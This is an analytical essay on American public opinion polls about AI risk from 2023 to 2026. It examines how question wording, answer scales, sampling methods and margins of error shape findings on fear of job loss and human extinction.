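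Surveys disagree more about how concern varies with age. Eom and colleagues found that 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 rated AI highly risky for society, falling steadily with age to 44 per cent of those 65 and over. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53 per cent of those 40 and older. But Quinnipiac found almost no difference between generations in general concern. It did find that younger generations were much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, with 81 per cent of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) expecting this, compared with 57 per cent of people born before 1946. Two months later, CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to cut jobs.

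CBS suggested that young people fear AI less because they know it better. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac looked at a similarly AI-literate generation and concluded that fluency with AI and optimism about work were moving in opposite directions. Both explanations sound sensible, so plausibility alone is not a good reason to rely on either. Quinnipiac called random telephone numbers while CBS used YouGov's online panel, and differences in sampling and wording may well explain the conflict.

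In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI more tended to worry less about it. Of those who used it at work every day, 54 per cent worried about job loss, compared with 70 per cent of those who did not use it at all. The 6 per cent who used it daily both at work and at home worried less than the general public about every harm on the list. Anthropic suggested that practice may teach people to work alongside AI and may also show them its limits. It also said that the difference among its heaviest users probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. This seems the safer reading, since people who dread AI are unlikely to start using it daily.

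People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those who had not gone beyond high school, although graduates use AI more. Lange and Rozen reported that 50 per cent of graduates used it regularly, compared with 34 per cent of people without degrees. If worry rises with education and falls with AI use, graduates who avoid AI should be the most worried. Fears also varied by occupation. The Decoder noted that 61 per cent of people in arts, design and education feared cognitive dependency, compared with 39 per cent in construction.

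Half of the people who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. But only about 200 people claimed to know a great deal, and they were also the most likely to be very excited. Travis M. found no relationship between knowledge and concern in his sample. People rated their own knowledge in both studies, so a confident reader of headlines may have rated their knowledge as highly as an engineer did.

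### How experts and the public differ

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of whom were also in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, which ranged from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI will destroy humanity". They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

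| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Good overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more to happen than the public did, and feared it less. In a statistical model of the overall verdict, perceived benefit counted about three times as much as perceived risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Neither group was enthusiastic, and even the experts' average verdict was slightly negative.

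The public and the experts broadly agreed on which developments were more likely than others, but disagreed about the most frightening ones. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or leave people lonely. The experts were more inclined to expect better health, AI that favours certain groups of people, and AI with a sense of humour.

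The size of the gap is uncertain. The expert group was 78 per cent male with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was about half female with a median age of 51. Women worry more than men in most American surveys, so some of the gap may reflect sex rather than expertise. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and public email addresses, and about 450 invitations produced 119 usable responses. Each expert rated 15 scenarios, which gave only about 25 expert ratings per scenario, compared with about 230 from the public. The experts' average for any one scenario could easily be off by 10 points or more.

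Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* that, among the public respondents, perceived risk and benefit together explained 96 per cent of the differences in how favourably people rated the scenarios. How likely a scenario seemed made no significant difference. A German who thinks AI control of the courts would be dreadful thinks so whether or not she expects it to happen, which is one more reason to treat concern and perceived likelihood separately.

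AI experts are no more united than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI specialists to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people wrongly rule it out as impossible. Another thought the pressing problem was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and a third objected that current methods do not lead to general AI. The public can therefore hear Geoffrey Hinton warn of extinction and a different professor dismiss the warning, even though both are genuine experts.

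### What people picture when they think of the danger

Americans seem to worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. CBS found the same order that month. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which nearly nine in ten adults said it was at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would attack the United States with AI within 20 years.

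This may partly be because many people think of AI as a tool that follows orders. Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". 41.5 per cent agreed at least somewhat, about a third disagreed and the rest took no side. To people who agree, the idea of a rogue AI makes little sense. Only 22 per cent thought such systems could make the right decisions without supervision, so people who see AI as a tool seem to picture an unreliable one, used by somebody they don't trust.

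People also have moral fears about AI, which lists of harms tend to miss. In the same survey, 59 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should never be crossed, and 64 per cent agreed that it would become too difficult to say what is human and what is not. Yet more people thought AI would make life better for the average person (45 per cent) than worse (35 per cent), and about half disagreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits.

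Interviews bring out motives that tick-box questions cannot. In a 2024 study described by Brauner and colleagues, Jensen and others interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups said that AI systems carry the values and biases of their makers. They objected to secrecy, development for profit and the prospect of wider inequality, and they wanted a human in charge where the stakes were high, as in medicine. The biggest barrier to their trust was that a machine cannot feel empathy. Extinction does not appear in the summary of their views, though 45 interviews are too few to show how common any view is.

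In a 2019 British study by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, about half of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots. Participants felt powerless over its development, which they thought governments and corporations controlled. Earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a narrow set of risks, but seven years after the British study, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* found that participants identified a wide range, which varied with how the technology was used. Many wanted users and the public, as well as government and industry, to help deal with these risks.

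People who know chatbots well may see a warning about AI differently from those who think of metal robots. When a chief executive says his technology could go "quite wrong", listeners are left to imagine how. On this evidence, many will think of a lost job, a cloned voice asking for money, or government surveillance.

### What one survey cannot show

A single poll cannot show whether a fear is new, as the Reuters/Ipsos figure of May 2023 illustrated. It also cannot explain why young people are more pessimistic about AI. They may become less pessimistic as they settle into work, or their generation may stay suspicious of AI into old age. To find out, a pollster would have to track people born in the same years for a long time.

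A single survey also records each person's answers on only one day. On Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers, some people who marked job loss in November would have left it blank in January without changing their views. Such changes in answers partly cancel out across 52,000 people, so the national percentage can stay steady even when many individuals would answer differently.

Anthropic has said it will repeat its survey regularly and treats the first wave as a baseline. Fieldwork for that wave ended nine months before the warnings of September 2026. Even if a later wave found a large rise in the 27 per cent who feared a rogue AI, the comparison would not show how much of the rise came before the warnings.

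## How wording and sampling shape the figures

Between October 2025 and October 2026, pollsters reported that anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent of Americans believed or feared that AI could end humanity. Changing opinion explains little of that range. Two polls with random samples, published three weeks apart in autumn 2026, found 33 and 73 per cent.

The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity (YouGov, 2025). In February and March 2026, YouGov asked its panel about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned. In the Politico poll of September 2026 mentioned earlier, which the London firm Public First ran, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans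 see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

The table lists these alongside the other three main polls. Entries in quotation marks are the pollster's own questions, and the rest are based on published descriptions of the questions.

| Poll | Dates | Question | Answers counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, for The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 3,008 registered voters | 27% |
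| ABC News, with The Washington Post and Ipsos | 9 to 13 October 2026 | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 2,545 adults, probability panel | 33% |
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March 2026 | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth | Very (14%) or somewhat (26%) concerned | 2,177 citizens, opt-in panel | 41% |
| YouGov, for Yahoo | 23 to 27 October 2025 | How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity one day | Likely | 1,770 adults, opt-in panel | 53% |
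| The Express Tribune, on Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain (17%), significant (20%) or moderate (26%) | 2,064 adults, online | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | Very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned | Adults, random telephone numbers | 73% |

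### Where the count stops

In Politico's results, 17, 37 or 63 per cent of Americans saw a danger of AI destroying humanity, depending on how far down the response scale one counts. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent also combines the very concerned and the somewhat concerned, while the ABC figure covers only people who called the risk high.

The three polls are much closer when only the answers near the top of each scale are counted, with 38 per cent very concerned, 37 per cent seeing a significant risk or worse, and 33 per cent seeing a high risk. Some of that agreement may be chance, since the polls asked different questions and offered different answers. Still, it suggests that about a third of Americans were seriously alarmed in September and October 2026, and that most of the gap between 33 and 73 per cent comes from how each poll treated the mildly worried. "Moderate risk" is especially vague,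 since one respondent might use it for a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and another for a 50 per cent chance.

The 27 and 53 per cent are harder to reconcile, because both polls asked about likelihood. The Argument's restriction to registered voters cannot explain the gap. Registered voters made up 951 of the 1,215 adults in a survey by Ipsos (2026) that August, so The Argument's sample leaves out about a fifth of adults. Even if all of them thought extinction likely, the 27 per cent would rise only to about 43. The verbs probably matter more, since someone who expects AI to wreck civilisation but leave survivors could agree that it will "destroy humanity" and deny that humanity will go extinct. Yahoo's respondents also rated a series of statements about what AI might do, which creates other problems, discussed below.

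### What "concerned" measures

Quinnipiac's question asks about future systems that could potentially threaten survival, so someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the statistics site Our World in Data, Roser (2026) took the 73 per cent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That holds if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but the figure does not show that 73 per cent think the threat is likely.

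YouGov's long-running version of the question asks "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" of AI ending the human race. Critics objected in 2023 that respondents can read this as asking either how worried they are, given how probable they think the event is, or how bad the event would be, to which almost anyone could reply "very". People who read it the second way raise the figure without expecting the event to happen. The critics could not say by how much, and the answers don't show which reading a respondent had in mind.

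People's concern about a risk can differ widely from how likely they think it is. In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of the respondents, 62 per cent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI, the two figures were almost equal, at 44 and 46 per cent. Perhaps believers see no point in worrying about what God decides, or do not regard the end of the world as bad.

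Naming a cause can also raise concern, because a vivid cause gives people something to picture. In the same survey, YouGov asked about the end of the human race before mentioning any cause, and 43 per cent were concerned. Later, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov called this a case of the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a specific event more probable than the broader event that includes it.

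The question about "a technology" partly tests whether the word "AI" has this effect. Technology includes AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so concern about it should be at least as high as concern about AI alone. It was 41 per cent in early 2026, while YouGov found 43 per cent for AI in June 2025, a difference too small to mean much. Either the word "AI" raises some worry that "a technology" does not, or most people who hear "a technology" in this setting think of AI anyway.

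Some survey questions ask about harm only under a stated condition. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reported a survey of 2,000 adults in which half thought significant harm to humanity very likely if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards. A respondent could give that answer and still think harm fairly unlikely overall. If he puts the chance of harm at 80 per cent without safeguards and 5 per cent with them, and thinks there is a one in four chance that companies will skip them, his overall estimate is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 24 per cent. Quoting the survey figure without its condition would therefore make the public seem much more pessimistic than the survey supports.

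### Middle answers and "don't know"

Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It swaps the order of the first two answers between respondents, because some people favour whichever they see first, and always puts the middle answer last. Gallup (2026) also offers a middle answer, that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent of its respondents chose it. Quinnipiac offers only more harm or more good, so respondents have to decline the question to stay neutral.

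The next table shows how much this matters. Its last column leaves out everyone who took a middle position or gave no opinion.

| Survey, 2026 | Negative | Positive | Neither, unsure or no answer | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 52% | 9% | 39% | 85% |
| Gallup, May | 39% | 9% | 52% | 81% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 39% | 11% | 50% | 78% |
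| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 53% | 34% | 13% | 61% |
| ABC News, with The Washington Post and Ipsos, October | 57% | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The share with a positive view ranges from 9 to 42 per cent and varies closely with the answer options. When a survey offers a neutral answer, people who are mildly favourable to AI seem more likely to choose it than people who are mildly hostile. When people have to choose a side, many lean towards AI. Pew's ratio of almost six to one therefore describes settled feeling fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how the public would divide if it had to vote.

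Roser compared questions from four of these surveys and one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and concluded that wording changes the size of the negative balance but never its direction. This is right for judgements about AI's effect on society or daily life. But the "no matter how you ask" in his title goes a little too far, because the negative balance depends on asking about society or about AI in general. When the ABC poll asked whether AI was good or bad for respondents personally, they split 50 to 49 in favour of good. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, more people thought that using AI in science and technology would make the average person's life better than thought it would make it worse.

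How pollsters treat undecided people can move a figure by several points, even when the question stays the same. In YouGov's question about "a technology", 41 per cent were concerned, 45 per cent were not, and about 14 per cent were unsure. Excluding the unsure raises concern to 48 per cent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) keeps them in its totals, as most careful pollsters do. Only about 2 per cent had no opinion on Quinnipiac's extinction question, perhaps because telephone interviewers read out the answers and seldom include "not sure", so voters with no real view say "somewhat concerned" to be polite.

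### Agreeing by habit, and the order of questions

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which researchers call acquiescence. It is hard to spot from a single question, but pairs of opposed statements can reveal it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), which uses the same survey as the paper by Eom and colleagues, found that 69.5 per cent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 per cent agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least 21 per cent agreed with both. Because a technology can have both kinds of outcome, this overlap is weak evidence of acquiescence.

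The Yahoo poll gives a stronger hint. Creative Collaboration's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025), a repost of an Android Central column, reported that 61 per cent of respondents also thought it likely that AI would never surpass people. Since 53 per cent thought it likely that AI will destroy humanity, at least 14 per cent must have called both likely. A few may have meant that people would use AI to destroy humanity. Others were probably ticking "likely" down the list. If even 10 per cent of the sample did that, the 53 per cent would not be a majority without them.

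Earlier questions can also affect answers by bringing considerations to mind, as Zaller and Feldman's account of survey answers would predict. YouGov was able to test this with two polls in April 2023. The first, of 20,810 adults, asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, then whether to pause development, quoting the "profound risks" in the pause letter, and then how concerned people were about AI ending the human race. It found 46 per cent concerned. After complaints that the earlier questions had primed people, YouGov ran the second poll, which dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question to the end and listed AI alongside eight other threats. It did not ask about concern if a person had called extinction by AI impossible, as 10 per cent did. It again found 46 per cent concerned.

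The match is reassuring, but YouGov had changed several things at once. Excusing sceptics should lower concern, while spending several minutes on asteroids, plagues and nuclear war could raise it, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

The second poll also tested wording. YouGov randomly gave each person one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57 per cent with no context, 61 per cent when the question described the letter, and 60 per cent when it added the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording made little difference. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the test could detect only differences of more than 7 points. The wording that drew 61 per cent here had drawn 69 per cent in the first poll, a bigger gap than any between the three versions. YouGov ran the first poll just after the letter appeared and put the question in a different place in the questionnaire.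 Either difference could account for the drop.

Asking people to choose from a list produces a different kind of figure from asking about AI alone. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likeliest causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent. Robots or AI came fifth with 16 per cent, behind climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Ten weeks later, 53 per cent of Yahoo's sample, drawn from YouGov's panel, said AI was likely to destroy humanity. The two results are compatible, because a person can think AI is likely to destroy humanity and still consider three other causes likelier.

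A fixed list of answers can also hide an issue. The Ipsos survey of August 2026 asked for the most important problem facing the country and offered 14 named answers, from the economy to public health, but not AI. Respondents most worried about AI had to choose "other", which drew 7 per cent in all, or treat it as a worry about jobs. If a company warning made AI the top concern of a few per cent of Americans, the results might not show it.

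### Who ends up in the sample

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses or telephone numbers. Quinnipiac dials random numbers. Pew, Gallup and Ipsos recruit standing panels at random, mostly by post, and question some of the members for each poll. Fox News draws from a national file of registered voters, and for an April 2026 poll it reached 751 by telephone and 250 through a texted link. The margin of error is meaningful because the pollster knows each person's chance of selection.

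Most of the people selected for a survey never take part. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, recruited 24.9 per cent of the people it approached for its panel, and 29.7 per cent of the members it invited to a July 2026 survey completed it. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall response rate of 7.4 per cent. If people who are anxious about technology are less willing to join a panel, random selection does not prevent the sample from underrepresenting them.

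Opt-in samples are drawn from volunteers. YouGov, for example, invites readers of its articles to join its panel and "get paid to share your thoughts". It then chooses and weights respondents to match the population in age, sex, race, education, past vote and other traits. This works if the volunteers in each group think like the rest of that group, but people who spend a lot of time online may think differently about AI. In Britain, Sturgis and Kuha found in 2022 that an online panel gave a far higher rate of problem gambling than random samples interviewed in person, probably because problem gamblers are often online. We don't know whether heavy internet users worry more or less about AI than other people, so we can't tell which way any error would run.

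Opt-in panels also attract bogus respondents, who click through for the payment without reading. Roser left such polls out of his comparison and cited an extreme example, in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its random panel, 3 per cent did. If bogus respondents agree with everything and 3 per cent of honest ones agreed, more than one in six of the young respondents in the opt-in poll would have had to be bogus to produce the 20 per cent figure.

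Respondents who agree to everything distort the figures most for rare opinions. If they make up 5 per cent of the sample, a true 3 per cent becomes nearly 8. A true 27 per cent becomes about 31, which hardly changes the conclusion. Comparisons over time are affected least. If the true share rises from 27 to 32 per cent and the share who agree to everything stays at 5 per cent, the poll will show a rise of 4.75 points instead of 5.

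Pollsters of both kinds try to catch careless answers. AP-NORC removed 83 interviews from its July survey because respondents had skipped at least half of the questions, finished in under a third of the usual time, or given the same answer all the way down a grid. *AI Toplines* (2026) is a web-panel poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours tighter rules for AI. Its weighting accounted for whether respondents passed attention checks.

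Sample type does not explain the differences in the extinction table, however. The two polls known to have random samples produced 33 and 73 per cent, and the two YouGov figures, from volunteers, fall between them. The question and how the answers are counted seem to matter more on this subject than how the pollster found the respondents.

### Margins of error that are not comparable

Weighting makes a survey less precise because some respondents count more than others. In YouGov's August 2025 survey the weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent counted almost 100 times as much as another. YouGov published a margin of error of 3.8 points, adjusted for the weights, whereas a random sample of 1,128 people with equal weights would have a margin of 2.9. Pollsters express this loss as a design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample inflate the variance.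 The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults had a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points, which makes it about as precise as an equal-weight random sample of 790.

Some pollsters don't adjust their margins of error for weighting. The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 people and Politico's of 2,064 both had a published margin of 2.2 points, which is what the textbook formula gives for equal weights. The institute's pollster, however, said it had weighted its sample. With Annenberg's design effect, the margin would be 2.8 or 2.9 points. A reader who compares published margins may therefore trust the less careful poll more. Margins of error also don't cover errors from wording, non-response or bogus answers.

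### Testing a change between two polls

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll that finished on 20 September 2026, in the weeks after the company warnings. The poll found that 39 per cent of Americans judged AI's effect on society to be negative, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share since the series began in March.

Both polls have sampling error, so the difference between them has more error than either. If the polls use separate random samples, the standard error of the difference, its typical size when nothing has changed, is

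SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. The August figure probably comes from the Ipsos survey of 1,215 adults on 21 to 24 August, and any sample of about that size would give nearly the same result:

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) = 0.0194, or 1.9 points.

By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here is 3.8 points. The rise of 3 points is about 1.5 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in eight. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7. Because 36 and 39 are rounded, the unrounded gap between the samples could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points, and a gap of 4 would be just large enough to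 be significant.

The 3-point rise is within the noise, so opinion may or may not have moved. The record high is weaker evidence of a change than it seems, because even if opinion had stayed the same throughout, the latest of, say, five readings would be the highest one time in five.

News reports tend to misjudge changes between polls in one of two ways. Some compare a change with the margin of error of a single poll, about 3 points, and so report changes too small to rule out sampling error. Others dismiss any change unless the two polls' margins don't overlap, which would take a gap of about 6 points and would hide many real shifts.

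Detecting small effects takes much larger samples than most news organisations pay for. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 3-point rise from 36 per cent, a pollster needs about 4,000 people in each poll. Detecting the 1.5-point effect of the hypothetical hearing described earlier would take more than 16,000. Anthropic's survey is large enough to detect such small effects, provided the company asks the same question in later waves.

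Party differences are harder still to track. In the August survey, Ipsos reported a margin of error of 5.6 points for Republicans and 5.3 for Democrats. For the gap between the parties, the margin is √(5.6² + 5.3²), or 7.7 points, and for a change in that gap from one poll to the next it is about 11. Zaller's model predicts party supporters will move apart once their leaders take opposite sides on a warning. If the gap widened by 8 points, two polls of this size would probably not detect it.

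## Repeated polls from 2021 to mid-2026

Pollsters can track changes in opinion by asking a new sample of people an identically worded question each time. This design, called a repeated cross-section, shows how opinion changed in the population but not which people changed their minds. Few such series exist for AI. Our World in Data noted that most surveys capture opinion at a single moment, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of existing surveys, found mixed evidence on whether the public was becoming more or less positive about AI.

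### Concern about AI in daily life

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew changed the wording slightly after the first round in 2021 and has kept it the same since.

| Field dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, aged 50 to 64 |
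|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the rise in public worry about AI in Pew Research Center's polls came between December 2022 and August 2023. In the three years since, the total has stayed within two points of 52 per cent. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes a public that has grown more worried "over the years", which is true if only the first and last readings are compared.

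OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twelve days before Pew's December round began, and that round found concern almost unchanged from 2021. The jump came after that round, which makes it harder to attribute to the release itself, although most people first tried ChatGPT or heard about it later.

Much else happened in the 32 weeks between the two rounds. In February, Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, the pause letter came out, and Goldman Sachs estimated that AI might affect 300 million jobs. NTD's *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity’s Future, Poll Finds* (2023) mentioned that estimate alongside the Reuters/Ipsos figures. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, Hollywood's writers went on strike with limits on AI among their demands, Altman testified, and the Center for AI Safety published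 its extinction statement. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety promises at the White House. Pew polled only before and after these events, so its results can't show how much each contributed to the 14-point change.

The 2023 survey shows that concern did not rise only because more people had heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), a survey of 11,201 adults, found that 33 per cent had heard a lot about AI, up 7 points since December 2022. Concern rose from 31 to 47 per cent in this group, and from 39 to 58 per cent among those who had heard a little. Because those who had heard a lot were less concerned in December, overall concern would have fallen by about half a point (0.07 × 8) if both groups had kept their December views and 7 per cent of the public had moved from the less informed group to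 the better informed one. What people heard or saw about AI must therefore also have mattered.

Overall concern levelled off after 2023, but age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Ageing explains a little of the fall. Over those three years, people who were in their late forties in 2023 replaced about a fifth of the older group. If they were typical of adults aged 30 to 49, whose concern was 11 points lower, their arrival would take about 2 points off the group's figure, leaving the other 10 unexplained.

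Concern also diverged by party. Pew Research Center (2025) found that it rose among Democrats from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025, while it fell 9 points among Republicans between 2023 and 2025. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made faster AI development a goal of his government, so from Zaller's account of elite cues we would expect some Republicans to become less concerned. Polls from 2023 and 2025 can't show whether their concern began to fall before he took office.

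### Polls close to the hearing and the extinction statement

A change in opinion is easier to connect with an event when polls are closer together. Two well-known polls fall on either side of the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended the day before, 61 per cent agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent were unsure, according to TechSpot. Quinnipiac published its poll eight days after the hearing, and The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reported that 54 per cent thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 per cent thought it would help.

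The Quinnipiac figure, from just after the hearing, was 7 points lower than the Reuters/Ipsos figure from just before it, but this doesn't show that the hearing reduced fear. Ipsos asked people online whether they agreed with a statement, while Quinnipiac asked people by telephone to choose between a threat and a help. People's tendency to agree with statements would raise the Ipsos figure but not the Quinnipiac one. Neither pollster has readings from both before and after the hearing.

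TechSpot also confused the figures, writing "over two-thirds (61%)", apparently by combining two results from the same poll. The Reuters story, which Inquirer carried as *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), reported that more than two-thirds were concerned about AI's negative effects and 61 per cent thought it could threaten civilisation.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) came closest to a proper comparison. It surveyed 2,444 adults in April 2023 (its write-up gives both the 14th and the 21st as the date) and another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, three days after the extinction statement came out. Both samples were volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers adjusted the results by multilevel regression and poststratification. They fitted a model that predicted each answer from a person's age, sex, race,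 income, education, party and state, then averaged the predictions according to how many people of each kind live in the United States. This corrects for having too many graduates in the sample, for example, but not for any differences between Prolific's graduates and other graduates.

Both surveys asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72 per cent in April to 68 per cent in June. Those answering "not at all" fell from 27 to 24 per cent, while those answering "a fair amount" rose from 21 to 24 per cent.

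Rethink Priorities summarised the change using the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen adult from June worries more than a randomly chosen adult from April, counting a tie as half. A value of 50 per cent would mean no change. The estimate was 52 per cent, with an uncertainty range that included no change and a very small fall in worry.

That caution seems right, although the share worrying at least a fair amount went from 28 to 32 per cent. The samples were not random and the model adds uncertainty, so the rise is less certain than the textbook formula for random samples implies, by which 4 points is about three standard errors and significant. If the rise was real, it was about the size of the effect calculated earlier for a hypothetical hearing that most adults heard about. It would also be the combined effect of everything that happened in those six weeks,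 including Hinton's departure, the hearing and the extinction statement.

In the June survey, an estimated 59 per cent of adults agreed with the statement itself and 26 per cent disagreed. When the researchers asked about support instead of agreement, 58 per cent supported it and 22 per cent opposed it. There are no April figures to compare with these, so they don't show that the signatories persuaded anybody. Most adults endorsed the claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while two-thirds hardly worry about AI.

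A Rethink Priorities result from April may help explain this. Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly linked to daily worry than either believing that AI might cause extinction within 50 years or believing that it would become more intelligent than people. Rethink Priorities suggested that job loss and similar harms are easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell on them because they feel able to do something about them. It also noted that an overall judgment of AI may reflect every kind of concern.

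The two surveys cannot be compared on perceived likelihood. In April respondents chose from labels such as "not at all likely" and "moderately likely", and 9 per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. In June respondents gave the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The average was 26 per cent, but half of adults gave about 15 per cent or less, the most common answer was around 1 per cent, and an estimated 13 per cent of adults would have answered exactly zero. The difference between 9 and 26 per cent does not show that fear nearly tripled, because the first figure is a share of people and the second is an average of their guesses over a much longer period.

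### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov has repeated its question on extinction over more than two years. The table adds the "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

| Field dates | Sample | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
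| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 43% |

Concern did not rise between the April and November 2023 readings, a period that included both the hearing and the extinction statement, and it may have fallen slightly. YouGov's weights in a later survey imply a design effect of about 1.7. If that applies here, the 3-point drop has a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95 per cent interval from a 6-point fall to no change. The November reading also came three days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, when AI was getting heavy news coverage.

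The full answers show a clearer change than the total does. YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found in April that 17 per cent of adults were not at all concerned. In YouGov's November poll, the share was 23 per cent, a rise far beyond sampling error. The "very concerned" share hardly moved, from 19 to 18 per cent, and the unsure share fell from 13 to 11 per cent. The "not at all concerned" group grew most, during months when some of the best-known people in the field warned of extinction. Some people in that group may have heard the warnings and rejected them. Others may have used a chatbot for the first time and found it hard to fear.

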